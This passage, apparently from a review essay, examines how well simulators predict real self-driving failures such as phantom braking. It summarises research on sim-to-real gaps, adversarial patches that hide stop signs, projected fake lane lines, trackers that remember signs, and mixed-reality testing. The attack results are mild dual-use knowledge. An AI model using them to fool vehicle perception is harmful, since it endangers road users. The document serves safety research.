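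The car completed the route with the reconstructed images, as the real car did, but it was outside the driving corridor 67 percent of the time, by about half a metre on average. The real car never left the corridor. The speed was fixed, so the network could not brake. If it had controlled the brakes, an offset of half a metre could have put a parked car in its path and caused a stop that was unnecessary on the real street.

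### A small car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made a larger comparison, using a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of the track built from a photograph. They tested three network designs that steer from camera images. They trained one version of each design on 30 real laps and another on 30 simulated laps, so the two settings used the same designs but different trained networks.

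All six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. The researchers then corrupted the camera images in 19 ways, such as adding blur or fog, at five strengths each. They also tested an adversarial perturbation, a fixed pattern added to the images to push the steering to one side. The table shows the total results for the three designs.

| Disturbance | Laps in each setting | Completed without leaving the track, simulated car | Completed without leaving the track, real car |
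|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All corruptions | 285 | 88 | 79 |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 4 | 14 |

Across all corruptions, the failure rates were close, at 31 percent of laps in simulation and 28 percent on the real track. But the same disturbance often had different effects in the two settings. Stocco and colleagues scored each lap by how badly and how early the car left the track. The scores matched for 58 percent of the corruptions, while the real car did worse for 27 percent and the simulated car for 15 percent.

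Success in simulation was a poor guarantee of success in the real car, which failed 25 of the 86 disturbed laps that the simulated car completed. Simulated failures were more reliable predictors, since the study's totals imply that the real car also failed roughly nine out of ten of the laps that the simulated car failed.

The driving agents failed less often in simulation than on real vehicles, especially when brightness, contrast or saturation changed. This is a concern for phantom braking because many Tesla owners mentioned sunshine and shadows in their complaints. However, the difference under these image changes came entirely from two of the three designs. The third completed five of these laps both in simulation and on a real vehicle.

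For the adversarial pattern, simulation erred in the opposite direction. Its results were worse than the real car's in 16 of 36 cases and the same in the other 20. Stocco and colleagues conclude that simulated attacks overestimate the number of failures, probably because real images are noisier and vary more. But software added the pattern to the real car's images too, so the test leaves out the difficulty of making a printed pattern work in changing light.

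Even without disturbances, the simulated and real cars followed different paths, although the networks' steering commands had statistically similar distributions. Comparing only the networks' outputs would therefore have missed the difference. The researchers suggest delays, friction, battery voltage and sudden changes in light as causes. The throttle was constant, so the study could not detect phantom braking.

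The simulator was still useful for choosing which real tests to run. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty by how much its output varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. Of the 86 laps that succeeded in simulation, they repeated only the 42 most uncertain on the real track and found 21 of the 25 failures.

### Attacks on small cars in 2026

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (March 2026) shows a kind of failure that is easy to miss in simulation. One attack calculated its changes to the camera image on the car's own computer during the drive, which raised the processing time per frame to about 35 times normal and cut the frame rate by 68 percent. A simulator that pauses while the agent computes would show the effect of the altered images but not of the delay.

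False lane lines from a projector barely changed the computer's processing speed but shifted the steering by 0.27 on the study's scale, compared with 0.02 in normal driving. Deliberate delays cut the frame rate by 75 percent but shifted the steering by only 0.07. The cars drove at 1 to 2 m/s, which may explain why outdated images affected the steering so little. At 7.5 frames a second, a car at 1.5 m/s moves 20 centimetres between frames, while a car at 30 m/s moves 4 metres.

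These tests had no simulated counterpart, and the researchers did not measure braking or whether the cars left their lanes. The tests show that such attacks can affect a physical machine, but not how well a simulator would have predicted the result.

### Hidden stop signs that the car still stopped for

An attack that fools a detector may not affect the vehicle, because the rest of the driving system can compensate. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied printed patches designed to hide stop signs. They filmed the signs outdoors from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often each detector found them. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates.

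In tests of five combinations of patch and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the car stopped for the sign in every run, although the most effective patch had a success rate of 71.2 percent against the detector alone.

That 71.2 percent is misleading because it averages nine distance ranges, including five beyond 20 metres where the detector could not find even a clean sign. Between 10 and 15 metres, it found the patched sign in 76 percent of frames and the clean one in 71 percent, so the patch had no useful effect there.

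Another patch did reduce detections, but too little at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the patched sign in 90 percent of frames. The tracker had therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake.

This protection has limits. When the simulated car could brake at only 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, one patch made it run the stop sign in 20 percent of trials with one tracker setting and 50 percent with another. Patches redesigned for the distances that matter raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. The protection was weaker for pedestrians than for stop signs. An existing pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in 47 percent of simulated trials, even before the researchers improved it.

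The method may also make the attacks look weaker than they are, because it deletes each detection independently. At a miss rate of 60 percent, the probability of six independent misses in a row is 4.7 percent. Real misses tend to come in clusters, so a tracker that forgets an object after six misses will lose it more often than it would if the misses were independent.

### Four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks of this kind on four unnamed commercial car models from 2023 and 2024, using 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign in all three runs. In the other two, both involving the same car and a stop sign, the patch hid the sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with the average of 52 percent that the original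 papers had reported against detectors the patches were not designed for.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system. The two results are compatible, because success against one product is weak evidence of success against others.

The cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, and the researchers recorded whether the dashboard displayed the sign. They did not test whether a car braked.

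They also found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. The three cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

### Why memory can make false objects worse

This memory makes a sign harder to hide but a false sign easier to create. Suppose the approach to a sign has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise what it detects, and an attack works in each stretch with probability f. An attack that hides a sign must work in every stretch, while one that creates a false sign needs to work only once:

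P(hidden sign) = fᵐ

P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the probabilities are 3 and 97 percent. This assumes that the stretches are independent. If the attack works either in all of them or in none, both probabilities are 50 percent, so the real difference is probably smaller.

The researchers applied formulas of this kind to measurements from publicly available detectors that the attacks had not been designed for. For two attacks from the same earlier paper, they estimated success rates of 12 percent for hiding a sign and 64 percent for creating a false one. They did not test false-sign attacks on the four commercial cars.

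The low success rate on commercial cars therefore may not apply to false obstacles. Signs also stay in one place, so a car can safely keep one in memory for a minute, but vehicles move, and trackers usually drop them within about three seconds.

A tracker can prolong phantom braking by keeping a false obstacle even briefly after it disappears. With the settings used in the 2023 study, Apollo's tracker accepts an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. At 20 frames a second, a false obstacle has to last 0.2 seconds to be accepted, and the tracker then keeps it for 0.3 seconds after it disappears. A car braking at 6 m/s² would slow by 1.8 m/s in those 0.3 seconds. Another tracker in the study drops an object after 40 misses, or two seconds, in which a car braking at the same rate would slow by 12 m/s.

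In tests, a Tesla stopped for a sign on a screen and a Kia stopped for reflections in mirrors, which suggests that phantom braking is a danger in real vehicles as well as in simulation.

### Real cars in simulated traffic

Engineers can test a complete vehicle in dangerous traffic without risk to anyone if the traffic is simulated. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives in an empty area while its software receives fully simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality testing, the software receives the car's own sensor data with simulated objects added.

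Lambertenghi and colleagues compared both methods with pure simulation and real driving, and reported that only mixed reality reproduced the real car's failures. This matters for phantom braking because a fully simulated image can't contain a real reflection. Their depth sensor data retained such errors. At each point, the software kept the nearer of the real and simulated distances, so a false reading close to the car would remain unless a simulated object was closer.

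*Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-size version at Ohio State University. A satellite receiver tracks the real car, CARLA moves a virtual car in the same way, and the virtual car's sensor data go to the real car's control unit. The team also trained an RL agent to brake for pedestrians. In simulation, it stopped in time from 15 m/s but braked abruptly at low speed. The same happened when they connected the real control unit to a simulated vehicle.

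Chen and colleagues report only manual driving of the real car, in which the real and virtual paths matched. They leave the effect of communication delays to future work. Such delays could be important because at 15 m/s, a position that is 0.1 seconds old places the virtual car 1.5 metres too far back. The obstacle then seems further away than it is, and the agent may brake late.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles that had learned when to make dangerous manoeuvres. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than waiting for such manoeuvres to occur naturally. To estimate a realistic crash rate, they weighted each outcome. For example, if the test makes a dangerous cut-in 1,000 times as common as on the road, a crash that follows it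 counts as a thousandth of a crash.

In principle, the same weighting could give a rate for excessive braking in response to traffic. It would not cover braking for shadows or reflections unless the researchers also knew how often those occur.

### A policy from the simulator in customers' cars

The company comma.ai has put a simulator-trained policy into a product. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, one trained in a simulator that shifts recorded camera images to new viewpoints and the other in a world model that generates the video. Both simulators included effects such as wind and delayed steering.

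They also trained a third policy only on recordings. It predicted human drivers' paths slightly better than the two simulator-trained policies, but in a separate simulator it passed only 5 of 24 tests of returning to a good position in the lane, while the other two passed all 24. As with the imitation-trained agents in CARLA, accuracy on recordings predicted driving performance poorly.

The simulators' shifted images contain flaws that grow with the distance from the recorded position, and the policy learned to use these flaws as a clue to the right action. This is another version of the brake-light shortcut, and the flaws are absent on a real road. Goff and colleagues reduced the problem by adding noise that limits how much information the image network can pass on.

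Both versions were then installed in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for production cars. Over about two months, 500 users made 87,073 trips with them. Drivers had the system switched on for 48 percent of the distance with one version and 52 percent with the other. Steering learned in a simulator was evidently good enough for regular use. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, so these figures do not measure safety.

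They also provide no evidence about phantom braking by the learned policy, because it controlled only the steering, while a conventional adaptive cruise control handled speed and braking. The image-shifting simulator is poorly suited to learning to brake, since it works well only within about 4 metres of the recorded position. If the recorded car kept its speed, a simulated car that brakes at 4 m/s² falls 4 metres behind it after 1.4 seconds.

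*Lao Siji* (2026) describes the reverse test, in which the production openpilot model runs unchanged in simulators built from real scenes. One of its scoring rules would hide much phantom braking. A drive without an at-fault collision or a departure from the road or route gets full marks if it covers at least 80 percent of the distance in the recording. An agent could therefore fall 20 percent short because of needless braking and still get full marks. If a following car ran into it, the collision would presumably not count either, because the following car would be at fault.

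### Measuring agreement

*SimFoundry* (2026), which concerns learned policies in general, uses two measures of how well simulated scores predict real ones. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the policies' simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation measures how far apart two policies' real scores are when the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and is 0 if the order is always right.

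Correlation and rank violation both help to choose the better of two policies, but a perfect score on both does not mean that the simulated rate of phantom braking is correct. If every policy brakes needlessly ten times as often on the road as in simulation, the correlation is still 1 and the rank violation is still 0. Similarly, the field test on Interstate 24 confirmed the direction of the predicted effect better than its size.

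*FlowSim* (2026) keeps a driving model fixed, replaces its real input with simulated input, and measures how much the output changes. The model's output on real input is the reference, even when that output is wrong. This suits phantom braking because a good simulator should make the model brake for the same shadow that makes it brake on the road.

None of these works compares a simulated rate of needless braking with a real one, but the comparison is feasible. If a car brakes needlessly about once in 1,000 km, a test of 10,000 km would produce about ten events. The 95 percent confidence interval would then run from 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 km, which is precise enough to detect a simulator error of a factor of ten. As with Cruise's data, somebody would still have to judge which braking events were unnecessary.
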